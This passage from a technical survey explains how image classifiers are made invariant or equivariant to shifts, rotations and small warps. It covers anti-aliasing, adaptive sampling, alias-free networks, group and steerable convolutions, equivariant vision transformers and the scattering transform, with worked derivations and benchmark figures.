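| Samples minus 0.3, clipped at zero | 0.2, 0 (sum 0.2) | 0, 0 (sum 0) |

The blur makes the sum independent of position, but subtracting a constant and clipping at zero makes it depend on position again. A ReLU layer with a negative offset does exactly this, and convolutional networks do something similar after nearly every convolution. Stronger blurring does not fix the problem. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with a wider filter and another with an ideal filter, which removes every frequency above the limit.

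A ReLU clips negative values to zero, which puts sharp corners into the signal, and sharp corners contain high frequencies. These frequencies cause aliasing even when the ReLU comes after the subsampling. A layer running on the coarse grid computes the same numbers as a layer with spread-out filters running at full resolution, followed by subsampling, so the ReLU's high frequencies are in effect present before the subsampling.

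### Blurred pooling

In 2019, Zhang proposed adding a blur to every subsampling layer. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, can be split into taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. Zhang's method blurs between these two steps. For the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max-pooling gives 0, 1, 0, 1, and after a one-place shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other and have the same sum. The method also replaces a strided convolution with a convolution at every position, followed by ReLU, the blur and the subsampling. This takes more computation, so Zhang left the first strided convolution of several networks unchanged.

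On ImageNet, the three filters that Zhang tried raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 points, with the widest filter helping most. They also raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring can remove useful detail. But the exact guarantee still covers only shifts by multiples of the total stride. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) argues that blurred pooling is neither strictly equivariant nor free of aliasing, and proposes a pooling operation with proofs that it is both. This operation fixes the subsampling step but not the nonlinearities after it.

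Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, argue that only some layers of a network could learn the blur by themselves. A filter several pixels wide can act as a blur, but the shortcut connections in ResNets subsample with 1 × 1 filters, which multiply all frequencies by the same factor and so cannot remove the high ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues added fixed blurs mainly at such points and placed them before the nonlinearity, whereas Zhang had placed them after it. They report that their version is more accurate than Zhang's and uses fewer, smaller filters. They aimed for accuracy, including on corrupted images, and their design does not guarantee invariance.

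### Adaptive sampling grids

With a stride of 2, the sampling grid can start on an even or odd row and an even or odd column of a two-dimensional map, which gives four possible grids. An ordinary layer always uses the same one. Chaman and Dokmanić compute all four sampled maps and keep the one with the largest sum of squares over all channels. A cyclic shift by one pixel only changes which grid produces which sampled map, so the same map is kept, possibly moved by one place. In the spike example, the grid that contains the spike is always chosen, so the sum is always 1. A ReLU after this step doesn't break the invariance, because it acts on the same numbers with or without the shift.

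If the network ends in a global average, its output is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by whole pixels, for every image and any weights. Chaman and Dokmanić measured 100% consistency even before training. This invariance requires the width of the feature map to be a multiple of the stride, because otherwise the grid does not line up where the image wraps around. *Doppler Invariant CNN for Signal Classification* (2025) gives the proof under this condition for one-dimensional signals. Ties between candidates also break the guarantee, but they are rare. In two variants with an added blur, they affected 2 and 10 of 50,000 ImageNet images.

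On CIFAR-10, adaptive sampling raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 from 90.9% to 100% and its accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%, without training on shifted pictures. Chaman and Dokmanić then turned the test pictures upside down to see whether the invariance extended to unfamiliar images. Consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2% for a network with blurred pooling and from 97.8% to 84.9% for one trained on shifted pictures. With adaptive sampling it stayed at 100%, but that network labelled only 45% of the upside-down pictures correctly, so the invariance did not help it recognise them.

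The rule for choosing a grid can be more complex, as long as it treats all candidate grids alike. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) trains a small network to score them, and *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to networks that compute with complex numbers.

In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (March 2026) use canonicalisation inside a layer. They find the largest value in the feature map, centre a set of smooth functions on it, and describe the map by its sums weighted by those functions. They report 100% consistency on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of rotated digits. They claim invariance to arbitrary shifts in the abstract, but their theorem covers only cyclic shifts by whole pixels, and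 its proof needs the largest value to be unique.

### Alias-free networks

A moving camera rarely shifts a picture by a whole number of pixels. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) defines a half-pixel shift by taking the one continuous curve that passes through all the samples and contains no frequency above the Nyquist limit, shifting it by half a pixel, and sampling it again. An adaptive grid does not guarantee invariance to such shifts, because the new samples are not a rearrangement of the old ones.

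Michaeli and colleagues rebuilt ConvNeXt so that every layer is equivariant to fractional shifts. Before each subsampling step, they remove all frequencies above the new limit with a Fourier transform. The harder part is the nonlinearity. ReLU and its smoother relative GELU create arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can hold. A polynomial creates only a limited range. Squaring a wave, for instance, doubles its frequency,

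cos²(ωx) = 1/2 + 1/2 cos(2ωx),

and a polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d. The network therefore uses a polynomial of degree 2 with trained coefficients. It resamples the map on a grid finer by a factor of (d + 1)/2, applies the polynomial, filters out the new high frequencies and returns to the original grid.

To derive the factor, let the original frequency limit be 1. The polynomial can create frequencies up to d, and on a grid finer by a factor z, aliasing turns the frequency d into 2z − d. The filter afterwards removes everything above 1, so aliasing does not affect the result if 2z − d ≥ 1, or z ≥ (d + 1)/2.

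The intermediate versions of the network support the argument about nonlinearities. With the subsampling and normalisation layers repaired, consistency under half-pixel shifts was 97.0%. It reached 100% only when Michaeli and colleagues added the finer grid around the nonlinearities. The finished network lost 1.1 points of accuracy, which they attribute mainly to the changed normalisation layers. The finer grid came from StyleGAN3, an image generator. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies it to newer generators, together with Michaeli and colleagues' filters.

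### Transformers

A vision transformer has no pooling layers, but it still subsamples the image by cutting it into patches. Turning each 16 × 16 patch into a vector is the same as a convolution with a stride of 16, so this step can be exactly equivariant to at most one shift in 256. Adding position vectors breaks equivariance to those shifts too. Encodings based on the distance between patches restore equivariance to shifts by whole patches, but not to smaller shifts.

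Michaeli and Soudry describe two earlier designs, by Ding and colleagues and by Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, that add adaptive sampling to transformers and guarantee the same answer for cyclic shifts by whole pixels. Their own 2025 design also aims to handle fractional shifts. A single filter strong enough for a stride of 16 would remove most of the detail, so they replace the patch step with several convolutions of smaller stride, each with a milder filter. They also drop the position vectors, a change that slightly raised accuracy in a separate test.

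The attention step needs a different change. Standard attention compares every patch with every other and passes the results through a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into weights. Michaeli and Soudry instead use attention of the form

Q f(KᵀV),

where the rows of Q, K and V stand for positions and the columns for channels. Each entry of KᵀV is a sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels. Both channels shift together, so the sum stays the same, even for fractional shifts if the channels are free of aliasing. Any function f of these sums is then invariant as well. Multiplying by Q mixes the channels with the same coefficients at every position, so the result shifts with the picture.

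Polynomial activations lowered accuracy considerably in this network, so they kept GELU on a finer grid, which makes the invariance only approximate. The table shows ImageNet results for both alias-free designs, with consistency measured under cyclic shifts. XCiT-Small is the transformer they modified.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
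| ConvNeXt, standard | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 84 hours |
| ConvNeXt, adaptive sampling | 82.1% | 100.0% | 93.2% | 93 hours |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 418 hours |
| XCiT-Small, standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

Adaptive sampling adds little to the training time but helps much less with half-pixel shifts. The alias-free versions take five to seven times as long to train as the standard ones, mostly because they resample repeatedly. Michaeli and colleagues expect better-optimised software to narrow this gap.

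### Cyclic shifts, borders and padding

These exact guarantees all apply to cyclic shifts, and no useful classifier could have one for realistic shifts. Suppose a classifier's label never changed when a picture shifted by one pixel, whatever new content entered at the border. After 224 such shifts in the same direction, a picture 224 pixels wide would consist entirely of new content, which could be any other picture. The classifier would therefore have to give all pictures the same label. Cyclic shifts avoid this because they bring in no new content, and 224 of them restore the original picture.

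Cyclic shifts sometimes match real ones. Michaeli and colleagues give the examples of an object moving across a uniform background, as in many medical images, and a panoramic camera, whose picture wraps round. For ordinary photographs, the guarantee covers only part of the change. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) writes a shift that fills the gap with zeros as a cyclic shift plus a remainder at the border. It proves that if a summary is unchanged by cyclic shifts, this zero-filled shift changes its output by at most twice the relative size of the remainder. Deep classifiers have no bound this small. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that each layer amplifies small differences at the border and spreads them inward, until invariance is lost even without subsampling. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) could still fool an alias-free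 network with a realistic one-pixel shift in about a tenth of cases, judging by the network's internal representation.

Convolutional layers also introduce a border effect. A filter at the edge of a map needs values from outside it, and most networks supply zeros. Take a row of six 1s and a filter that adds each value to its two neighbours. With zeros outside, the output is 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, and a second such layer gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5. The input was uniform, but the output depends on the distance to the edge, and every further layer carries this information one place deeper. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) makes the same point about image generators, where the zeros around a pixel indicate its position relative to the border. Later filters can use this information. Chaman and Dokmanić cite a 2020 paper by Kayhan and van Gemert for the finding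 that convolutional networks can encode absolute location.

A small experiment in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) isolates the effect of the border. Its network has two convolutional layers, no subsampling and a global average at the end, so by the sum argument it would be invariant if the picture had no edges. With zero padding, and with zeros filling the gap left by the shift, the predicted class stayed the same for only 85% of one-pixel shifts. Failures were most common for diagonal shifts, which replace both a row and a column. The test used 100 pictures and a briefly trained network, so it is weak evidence about large classifiers. Chaman and Dokmanić ran a similar comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With zero padding and shifted crops, adaptive sampling raised consistency from 90.8% to 95.1%, compared with 100% under cyclic conditions. Surrounding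 the picture with enough zeros would also remove the border effect, but it would take more memory and computation.

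## Layers built to rotate with the image

Reducing aliasing makes a convolutional network's outputs more consistent under shifts but helps little with rotations, because the filters slide across the image without turning. When an image turns by 90°, its vertical edges become horizontal, and a filter for vertical edges stops responding to them. Designers can make the output exactly invariant to a chosen group of rotations by running the whole network several times or by building the rotations into its layers.

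### Averaging over all copies

Let f(x) be the scores that some classifier gives a picture x, and let G be a finite group with |G| members, such as the four quarter turns. The simplest exact method runs the classifier on every transformed copy of the picture and averages the results:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G.

For any h in the group,

F(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ f(ghx) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g′x) = F(x), where g′ = gh.

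As g runs through the group, gh also takes every value exactly once, so the second step only reorders the sum. The proof holds for any f, even an untrained network.

Running a model on every transformed copy of a picture takes |G| runs, where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. That is four runs for the quarter turns, eight if the group also contains mirror reflections, and 200,704 for quarter turns combined with all cyclic shifts of a 224 × 224 picture.

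The proof also needs G to be a group, so it doesn't cover the similar vote that Engstrom and colleagues used as a defence. That vote combines the labels of several copies of the picture, each turned by up to 15°, and such turns do not form a group. If someone first turns the picture by 10°, the vote draws its copies from −5° to 25° instead of −15° to 15°, and its result may change.

Averaging also leaves the network's layers unchanged. Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, object that combining the outputs for rotated copies handles only rotations of the whole picture. Parts of a picture also appear at different angles, and the network still has to learn a separate filter for each angle. Worrall and colleagues point out that many first-layer filters in trained networks are rotated, scaled or shifted copies of one another.

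### Group convolution

*Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) describes a network that rotates its filters instead of the picture. Applying a filter to a rotated picture gives the same result as applying the oppositely rotated filter to the original picture and then rotating the output. So if a layer contains a filter in four orientations, 90° apart, a quarter turn of the picture produces the same four feature maps, each turned by 90° and in a different order.

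The first layer computes

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y), summed over all pixels y,

where f is now the picture, ψ is the filter, and g is a quarter turn followed by a shift. In an ordinary convolution g is only a shift. The output has one value for each combination of position and orientation.

A 3 × 3 picture with the rows 0 0 1, 0 0 1 and 0 0 0 shows a short bright bar on the right. A counterclockwise quarter turn changes the rows to 1 1 0, 0 0 0 and 0 0 0. The edge filter has the rows −1 1 and −1 1, so it subtracts the left half of each 2 × 2 window from the right half. The table gives the maps for all four orientations, with negative values clipped to zero and rows separated by slashes.

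| Bright side of the filter | Filter | Map for the original picture | Map for the turned picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | −1 1 / −1 1 | 0 2 / 0 1 | 0 0 / 0 0 |
| Top | 1 1 / −1 −1 | 0 0 / 0 1 | 2 1 / 0 0 |
| Left | 1 −1 / 1 −1 | 0 0 / 0 0 | 0 1 / 0 0 |
| Bottom | −1 −1 / 1 1 | 0 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 0 |

Turning the first map of the original picture, 0 2 / 0 1, by 90° gives 2 1 / 0 0, which is the "top" map of the turned picture. The original "top" map, turned the same way, becomes the "left" map. An ordinary layer with only the first filter would have failed to detect the bar in the turned picture, since its map would be all zeros.

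The input of the second layer is this stack of maps, so its filters need weights for orientations as well as positions:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h), summed over all positions and orientations h.

Suppose a second-layer filter covers a single position and adds the "right" and "top" maps there. In the original picture it gives 1 + 1 = 2 at the bottom right, where the bar ends in a corner. The same filter after a quarter turn adds the "top" and "left" maps, and in the turned picture it gives 2 at the top right, which is where the corner has moved. Equivariance follows from a substitution. If u transforms the input, the output at g becomes

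Σ f(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹uh) = [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g),

which is the old output moved by u. A ReLU acts on each value separately and so preserves this property. An added constant does too, provided that all orientations of a filter share it.

The network pools over all positions and orientations at the end. In the example, with the second-layer filter in all four orientations, the largest value is 2 and the sum is 8 for both pictures. Pooling over orientations earlier would discard how features face relative to one another, so the second layer could not distinguish a corner from two edges facing the same way. On rotated handwritten digits, Cohen and Welling found an error of 3.21% when every layer pooled over orientations and 2.28% when only the end of the network did.

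Each filter after the first layer has four slices, one per input orientation, so it has four times as many weights. Cohen and Welling compensate by halving the number of filters per layer. This also halves the number of inputs to each filter in the next layer, so the total number of weights stays the same. But the layer applies each filter in four orientations, so it does about four times as many multiplications.

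The 2026 network of Hölzl and colleagues keeps the total number of maps fixed instead, with a quarter of them for each orientation. It also splits the group convolution into two cheaper steps. First, it applies a 7 × 7 filter to each map separately, turned to match that map's orientation. Then it mixes the orientations at each position:

y[r] = Σ W[(s − r) mod 4] x[s], summed over the four orientations s.

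The weights W depend only on the difference between the orientations s and r, so this second step is a small convolution around the circle of orientations.

Group convolutions still lose some shift equivariance when they subsample. Cohen and Welling note that a layer with a stride of 2 stays equivariant to all four rotations but only to shifts by multiples of two pixels.

### Steerable filters for every angle

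A designer could use 8 or 16 filter orientations instead of four, but covering every angle by copying would take infinitely many. Worrall and colleagues avoid this with filters whose response to a rotated pattern follows from their response to the unrotated one. In polar coordinates, with distance r from the filter's centre and angle φ, these filters have the form

W(r, φ) = R(r) e^(i(mφ + β)).

The whole number m is the filter's rotation order. Training determines the radial profile R(r) and the offset β. The filter's values are complex numbers, so each response has a magnitude and an angle.

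If the pattern F under the filter turns by θ, then F(r, φ) becomes F(r, φ − θ). The response is the sum of W(r, φ) F(r, φ − θ) over the filter's area. Measuring φ from the turned pattern changes this to the sum of W(r, φ + θ) F(r, φ), and since

W(r, φ + θ) = e^(imθ) W(r, φ),

the new response is the old one multiplied by e^(imθ). Its magnitude stays the same and its angle advances by mθ.

With m = 1 and β = 0, an edge that is bright on the right gives an arrow pointing right. If the edge turns by 37°, so does the arrow. With m = 2, the arrow turns twice as far as the image, so it is back where it started after the image makes half a turn. This suits a straight line, which also looks the same after half a turn. With m = 0, the response stays the same when the image rotates.

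Two rules preserve this behaviour through many layers. First, the network may only sum responses of equal rotation order, because the sum of arrows that turn at different speeds has no simple behaviour. Orders add when one filter follows another, so two order-1 filters in sequence give a response of order 2. Harmonic networks therefore keep a separate stream of feature maps for each order, and Worrall and colleagues usually found orders 0 and 1 sufficient. Second, nonlinearities may change an arrow's length but not its direction. An ordinary ReLU would break this rule, because it keeps a response of 2 but clips it to zero when half a turn makes it −2. If the last layer has order 0, the output is invariant to rotation.

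### The kernel constraint

Harmonic networks and group convolutions look quite different, but both solve the same equation. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, treat a layer's features as a field, meaning a vector f(x) at every point x of the plane. When the picture rotates by g, each vector moves to a new place and may also change:

f(x) becomes ρ(g) f(g⁻¹x).

The matrix ρ(g) describes how the value at each point changes when the image is rotated by g, and it must satisfy ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Brightness is a field with ρ(g) = 1, because a pixel keeps its brightness when it moves. For a map of wind directions, ρ(g) is the rotation itself, because the arrows turn with the map.

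A convolutional layer has a kernel κ, which assigns a matrix of weights to each point. At the origin, its output is Σ κ(y) f(y). After a rotation of the input, the output there is

Σ κ(y) ρ_in(g) f(g⁻¹y) = Σ κ(gy) ρ_in(g) f(y).

For an equivariant layer this must equal ρ_out(g) Σ κ(y) f(y), whatever the input f. That is possible only if κ(gy) ρ_in(g) = ρ_out(g) κ(y) at every point, or in the usual form

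κ(gx) = ρ_out(g) κ(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹.

Rotations don't change a point's distance from the centre, so the constraint only links values of κ on the same circle and leaves the radial profile free. Suppose the input is brightness and the output should turn m times as fast as the picture, so that ρ_in = 1 and ρ_out(θ) = e^(imθ). Then κ(r, φ + θ) = e^(imθ) κ(r, φ), and setting φ = 0 gives

κ(r, θ) = κ(r, 0) e^(imθ).

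Once the designer has chosen a filter's value at one point of a circle, the constraint fixes all the others, so circular harmonics are the only solutions for such a layer. If the input turns n times as fast as the picture and the output turns m times as fast, the filter varies around the circle as e^(i(m−n)θ). The filter's rotation order and the input's therefore add up to the output's. Weiler and Cesa use real numbers instead of complex ones, which also allows kernels with frequency m + n.

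If input and output both have ρ = 1, the constraint becomes κ(gx) = κ(x), and only ring-shaped kernels satisfy it. A network whose feature maps all held a single rotation-independent number at each position could therefore never detect which way an edge faces. In group convolution, ρ(g) permutes the orientation channels, so an ordinary ReLU works. Most other choices of ρ need special nonlinearities, such as those that act only on a feature vector's length.

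The constraint on the kernels is linear, so software can compute a set of basis kernels before training, and the network learns only the weight of each. On a pixel grid, the layer's output is guaranteed to transform exactly with the image only for quarter turns and mirror reflections.

Weiler and Cesa also let later layers use a smaller symmetry group than early ones. Small features such as edges occur at every angle, but whole objects in photographs are mostly upright. Early layers can therefore be equivariant to all rotations and reflections, and later ones only to left-right reflection. Such a network can detect edges at every angle with the same weights and still tell a 6 from a 9.

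### Why equivariant linear layers are convolutions

Group convolution might seem to be just one of many ways to make a layer equivariant. Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved that for linear layers there is no other. For a finite group, with feature maps that have one value per group member, the argument is short. Any linear layer has the form

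(φf)(g) = Σ w(g, h) f(h), summed over all h in the group,

with a separate weight w(g, h) for each pair. Equivariance to a transformation u requires w(ug, uh) = w(g, h), so moving both members of a pair leaves the weight unchanged. Choosing u = g⁻¹ gives

w(g, h) = w(e, g⁻¹h),

where e is the transformation that changes nothing. The weight depends only on g⁻¹h, exactly as in Cohen and Welling's formula.

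The general theorem covers networks in which each layer is a linear map followed by a function that acts on each value separately. The group must be compact, like any finite group or the group of rotations about a point. It must also act transitively on each layer's positions, meaning that for any two positions, some transformation in the group takes one to the other. Under these conditions, all the layers are equivariant if and only if every linear map is a generalised convolution. Shifts of the infinite plane do not form a compact group, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis still applies to shifts with small modifications.

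Later work relaxed these conditions. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (Cohen, Geiger and Weiler, 2018) extends the result to feature fields, where equivariant linear maps correspond one to one with convolutions whose kernels satisfy the constraint above. *Universal Approximation Theorem for Equivariant Maps by Group CNNs* (2020) states that the linear result holds when the group is locally compact and unimodular and acts transitively. Shifts and rotations of the plane meet these technical requirements. Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, do not assume that the map is an integral against a filter. Their more general formula has an extra term for edge cases such as the identity map, which copies its input. No ordinary filter can do this on a continuous plane, because it would have to be infinitely narrow.

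Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, summarizes the theorem as stating that a network is equivariant if and only if it has a convolutional structure. This summary is easy to misread because the theorem assumes that every layer is equivariant, which an invariant output doesn't require. Averaging a network's outputs over rotated copies of an image gives an exactly invariant result even if none of the network's layers is equivariant to rotation. The theorem also doesn't apply to attention, which isn't linear because its mixing weights depend on the input.

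In *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces*, Nyholm, Carlsson and colleagues (2025) extend the theory of equivariant layers to non-linear ones. They replace the fixed kernel with a function that may depend on the whole feature map, and derive the constraint this function must satisfy for the layer to be equivariant. Convolution is the special case in which the kernel does not depend on the features. Self-attention with relative position encodings is another, and it is equivariant to shifts.

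### Vision transformers

Rotating an image by 90 degrees moves its patches to new places in the grid and also rotates the content of each patch. Self-attention can handle the movement unmodified, because it treats the patches as an unordered set. The rotated content causes a problem because the standard patch embedding maps an upright patch and a rotated one to unrelated vectors. Position encodings also cause a problem, because they stay in place while the patches move. *REViT* (2026) calls position encodings the biggest hurdle to a simple transformer that is equivariant to rotations and reflections.

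*A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) presents the most general of the 2026 designs. O(2) is the group of all rotations about a point and reflections in lines through it, and the framework covers its finite subgroups, such as the quarter turns. The patch step is an equivariant linear map, so applying a group element g to a patch multiplies its vector by a matrix ρ(g), as in a feature field.

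Attention compares a query vector q from one patch with a key vector k from another. In this design, equivariant maps compute both, so a rotation multiplies each of them by ρ(g). The matrices ρ(g) preserve inner products, which gives

⟨ρ(g)q, ρ(g)k⟩ = ⟨q, k⟩.

The attention scores and mixing weights therefore do not change. The output is a weighted sum of value vectors, each multiplied by ρ(g), so it is multiplied by ρ(g) too.

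The position encoding p has to satisfy ρ(g) p(g⁻¹a) = p(a) for every patch position a. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition by giving all positions in an orbit the same encoding. The four corners of the grid then share one encoding, and under quarter turns a 14 × 14 grid has 49 different encodings instead of 196. Ông and Bökman's condition also allows encodings that rotate with the image. Suppose each corner's encoding is an arrow pointing away from the centre. A quarter turn moves the top-right arrow to the top left and rotates it by 90°, so it matches the arrow that was already there. The set of encodings is therefore unchanged, even though each corner has a different one.

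The rest of Fu and colleagues' design is closer to Cohen and Welling. The patch step applies each filter in every orientation, and the layers that compute queries, keys and values use weights that depend only on the difference between orientations, as in the mixing step of Hölzl and colleagues. They also convert the Swin transformer, which computes attention within local windows and shrinks the grid in stages. If a layer shrinks a row of four positions by keeping the first and third, it will keep the original fourth and second when the image is rotated by 180 degrees. To avoid this mismatch, Fu and colleagues turn each orientation's map back to a standard orientation, subsample it there and turn the result forward again.

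Activation functions restrict how features can transform in these layers, as they do in steerable networks. Ông and Bökman prove that if the matrices ρ(g) describing how the group acts on the features commute with every function applied entry by entry, each ρ(g) must be a permutation matrix. Their network stores features in a form that rotations do not simply permute, so it converts them to a form that the group does permute before each activation function and converts them back afterwards.

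They also prove that if a single ordinary attention head can compute some equivariant function, a head with equivariant query, key and value maps can compute it too. A second theorem is that, with a fixed architecture, a network equivariant to a group is a special case of one equivariant to any smaller group inside it. Requiring more symmetry therefore never adds functions and usually removes some.

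*Quick ViTs* (2025) builds transformer layers for the eight quarter turns and reflections of a square. Ông and Bökman use hexagonal patches, which make 60° turns exact, but an ordinary photograph must first be resampled onto the hexagonal grid. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) extends the approach to a model without attention. It starts with equivariant convolutions and adapts Mamba, a design that processes patches in sequence, to features with an orientation dimension. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) treats exact rotation equivariance as difficult to enforce in a transformer and aims only for a position encoding that changes little under a small rotation.

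The groups in Ông and Bökman's framework contain rotations and reflections about the centre of the image, but no shifts. A transformer built on it can produce the same output for all four quarter turns of an image and still produce a different output when the image shifts by one pixel.

### Transformations outside the group

The theorems cover only the transformations the designer chose. A classifier that is invariant to quarter turns gives the same answer for a picture turned by 20°, 110°, 200° or 290°, but its construction doesn't guarantee the same answer for the upright picture.

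When an object turns in depth, a photograph x and the rotation g do not together determine the new picture gx. Rotations in three dimensions therefore do not act on photographs, even though they form a group. Photographs of a house and of a film set with an identical front can match pixel for pixel, but after half a turn the house would show a back wall and the film set would show wooden props. Group convolution can handle rotations in three dimensions if the data contain everything needed to produce the rotated version. Kondor and Trivedi give the example of networks for images painted on a sphere, where a rotation only moves values that are already there.

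A group convolution computes a value at every position for each transformation in the group other than shifts, and even a very coarse set of warps is too large for this. If nine control points can each stay put or move one step in any of eight directions, there are 9⁹ combinations, or about 387 million. Cohen and Welling acknowledge that listing every transformation may not be feasible for a large group.

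Small warps do not form a group, so the construction would have to include large ones. All smooth, reversible warps together form a group, but it has infinitely many parameters. Cohen and Welling's convolution applies to locally compact groups, which include groups of shifts and rotations but not the group of all smooth warps. Because the group of smooth warps is not locally compact, it has no uniform measure, which is needed to average over all its members.

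## Representations proved to change little under a warp

Group convolution cannot handle warps. Small warps can add up to one that turns a 1 into a 7, so the aim is stability to warps rather than exact invariance. The stability theorems concern a network's representation of a picture x, which is the list of numbers Φ(x) that the network computes from x and passes to its final classifying step. A small warp should change Φ(x) only a little, while a large warp may change it a lot. The final step can then learn to tell one digit from another.

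### Mallat's stability condition

Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, made this requirement precise. Let x_τ be the warped picture x(u − τ(u)). In the simplified form that Bruna and Mallat use, Φ is stable if there is a constant C such that

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ ‖∇τ‖

for every picture x and every small warp τ, where ‖∇τ‖ is the largest size of the gradient anywhere in the picture. Mallat's own version adds a term for the second derivatives of τ, which measure how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. This term is negligible if the warp is very smooth.

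A shift has a gradient of zero, so any representation that meets the condition is exactly invariant to shifts. A 2% stretch about the centre, τ(u) = 0.02u, has a gradient of 0.02 everywhere, even though it moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 2 pixels. The condition is demanding because the same C must work for all pictures, however fine their detail.

### Why Fourier magnitudes fail

The Fourier magnitude of a picture is the strength of each spatial frequency in it and is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts. Mallat uses the example of a small stretch to show that it is still unstable under warps.

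Suppose a picture contains stripes with 100 cycles across its width. Its Fourier magnitude has a narrow peak at 100, about one cycle wide if the stripes fill the picture. After a 2% stretch, only 98 cycles fit into the same width, so the peak moves to 98 and no longer overlaps the old one. The distance between the two sets of magnitudes is about √2 ‖x‖, as large as for two pictures with no frequency in common. With 5 cycles, the same stretch would move the peak by only 0.1 cycles, and the old and new peaks would almost coincide.

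For the 100-cycle stripes, C would have to be at least 1.41/0.02, or about 71. For stripes with 1,000 cycles, a stretch of 0.2% moves the peak by 2 cycles, so C would have to be at least 707. The required C grows without limit as the stripes get finer. A picture 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, so some constant exists at a fixed resolution, but it grows with the resolution.

Canonicalisation has the same weakness. If software aligns the original and stretched stripes at the centre, they are half a cycle out of step 25 cycles away, so the black stripes of one fall on the white stripes of the other. Bruna and Mallat prove that the distance between two aligned pictures is at least 1/(2π) times the distance between their Fourier magnitudes, so aligning the pictures cannot remove the instability.

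### Building the scattering transform

Mallat's solution, the scattering transform, replaces the endless waves of Fourier analysis with wavelets, which are short bursts of a wave that fade out on both sides. It uses scaled and rotated copies of one wavelet, and each copy responds to a band of frequencies whose width is proportional to its centre. If the copy tuned to 100 cycles responds to frequencies from about 70 to 140, the copy tuned to 1,000 cycles responds from about 700 to 1,400. A 2% stretch shifts the frequency of a 100-cycle pattern by 2 cycles and that of a 1,000-cycle pattern by 20, so both stay well inside their bands.

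The transform first convolves the picture with every wavelet ψ, which separates detail by scale and direction. But the resulting maps shift when the picture shifts, and averaging them over the whole picture gives zero, because a wavelet's positive and negative parts cancel. Mallat notes that any other linear operation that removes the dependence on position also gives zero.

The next step therefore has to be nonlinear, and the transform takes the modulus |x ⋆ ψ|. The wavelets are complex-valued, so each acts as a pair of filters a quarter of a wave apart. On a striped area, one filter responds with cos(ωu) and the other with sin(ωu). Each response averages to zero, but the modulus is √(cos²(ωu) + sin²(ωu)) = 1 everywhere. The modulus removes the rapid oscillation and leaves a smooth map of how strongly the pattern is present. Bruna and Mallat report that a nonlinearity must be the modulus,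 up to a constant factor of size 1, if it gives the same result whether applied before or after a warp, preserves the size of its input and never increases distances.

The transform then averages this map over windows of width 2^J pixels, so movements much smaller than the window barely change the output. The averaging also loses information about how the pattern's strength varies within the window.

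A second round of wavelets recovers part of it. Suppose a picture contains stripes of 100 and 104 cycles on top of each other, both within the band of one wavelet. The modulus then rises and falls 4 times across the picture, as two nearly equal musical notes produce a slow beat. The average removes this beat, but a second wavelet tuned to 4 cycles responds to it. The transform takes the modulus of that response and averages again. After two rounds, the output is

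||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ,

where φ is the averaging window, and further rounds continue in the same way. The outputs of all rounds together form the representation.

The result is a convolutional network with fixed filters. It needs few rounds, because each modulus moves the signal towards lower frequencies, where the averaging captures it. Bruna and Mallat measured the share of the signal's energy (its squared size) that each round captured on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, with an averaging window as wide as the picture. The first round captured 73%, the second 22% and the third less than 4%. Their classifiers use two rounds.

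### The theorem

Mallat's theorem applies to wavelets that meet certain technical conditions and to warps that are twice differentiable and have a gradient of at most 1/2. For a scattering transform S with m layers, counting the plain average of the picture as one,

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (‖τ‖/2^J + L ‖∇τ‖ + ‖Hτ‖).

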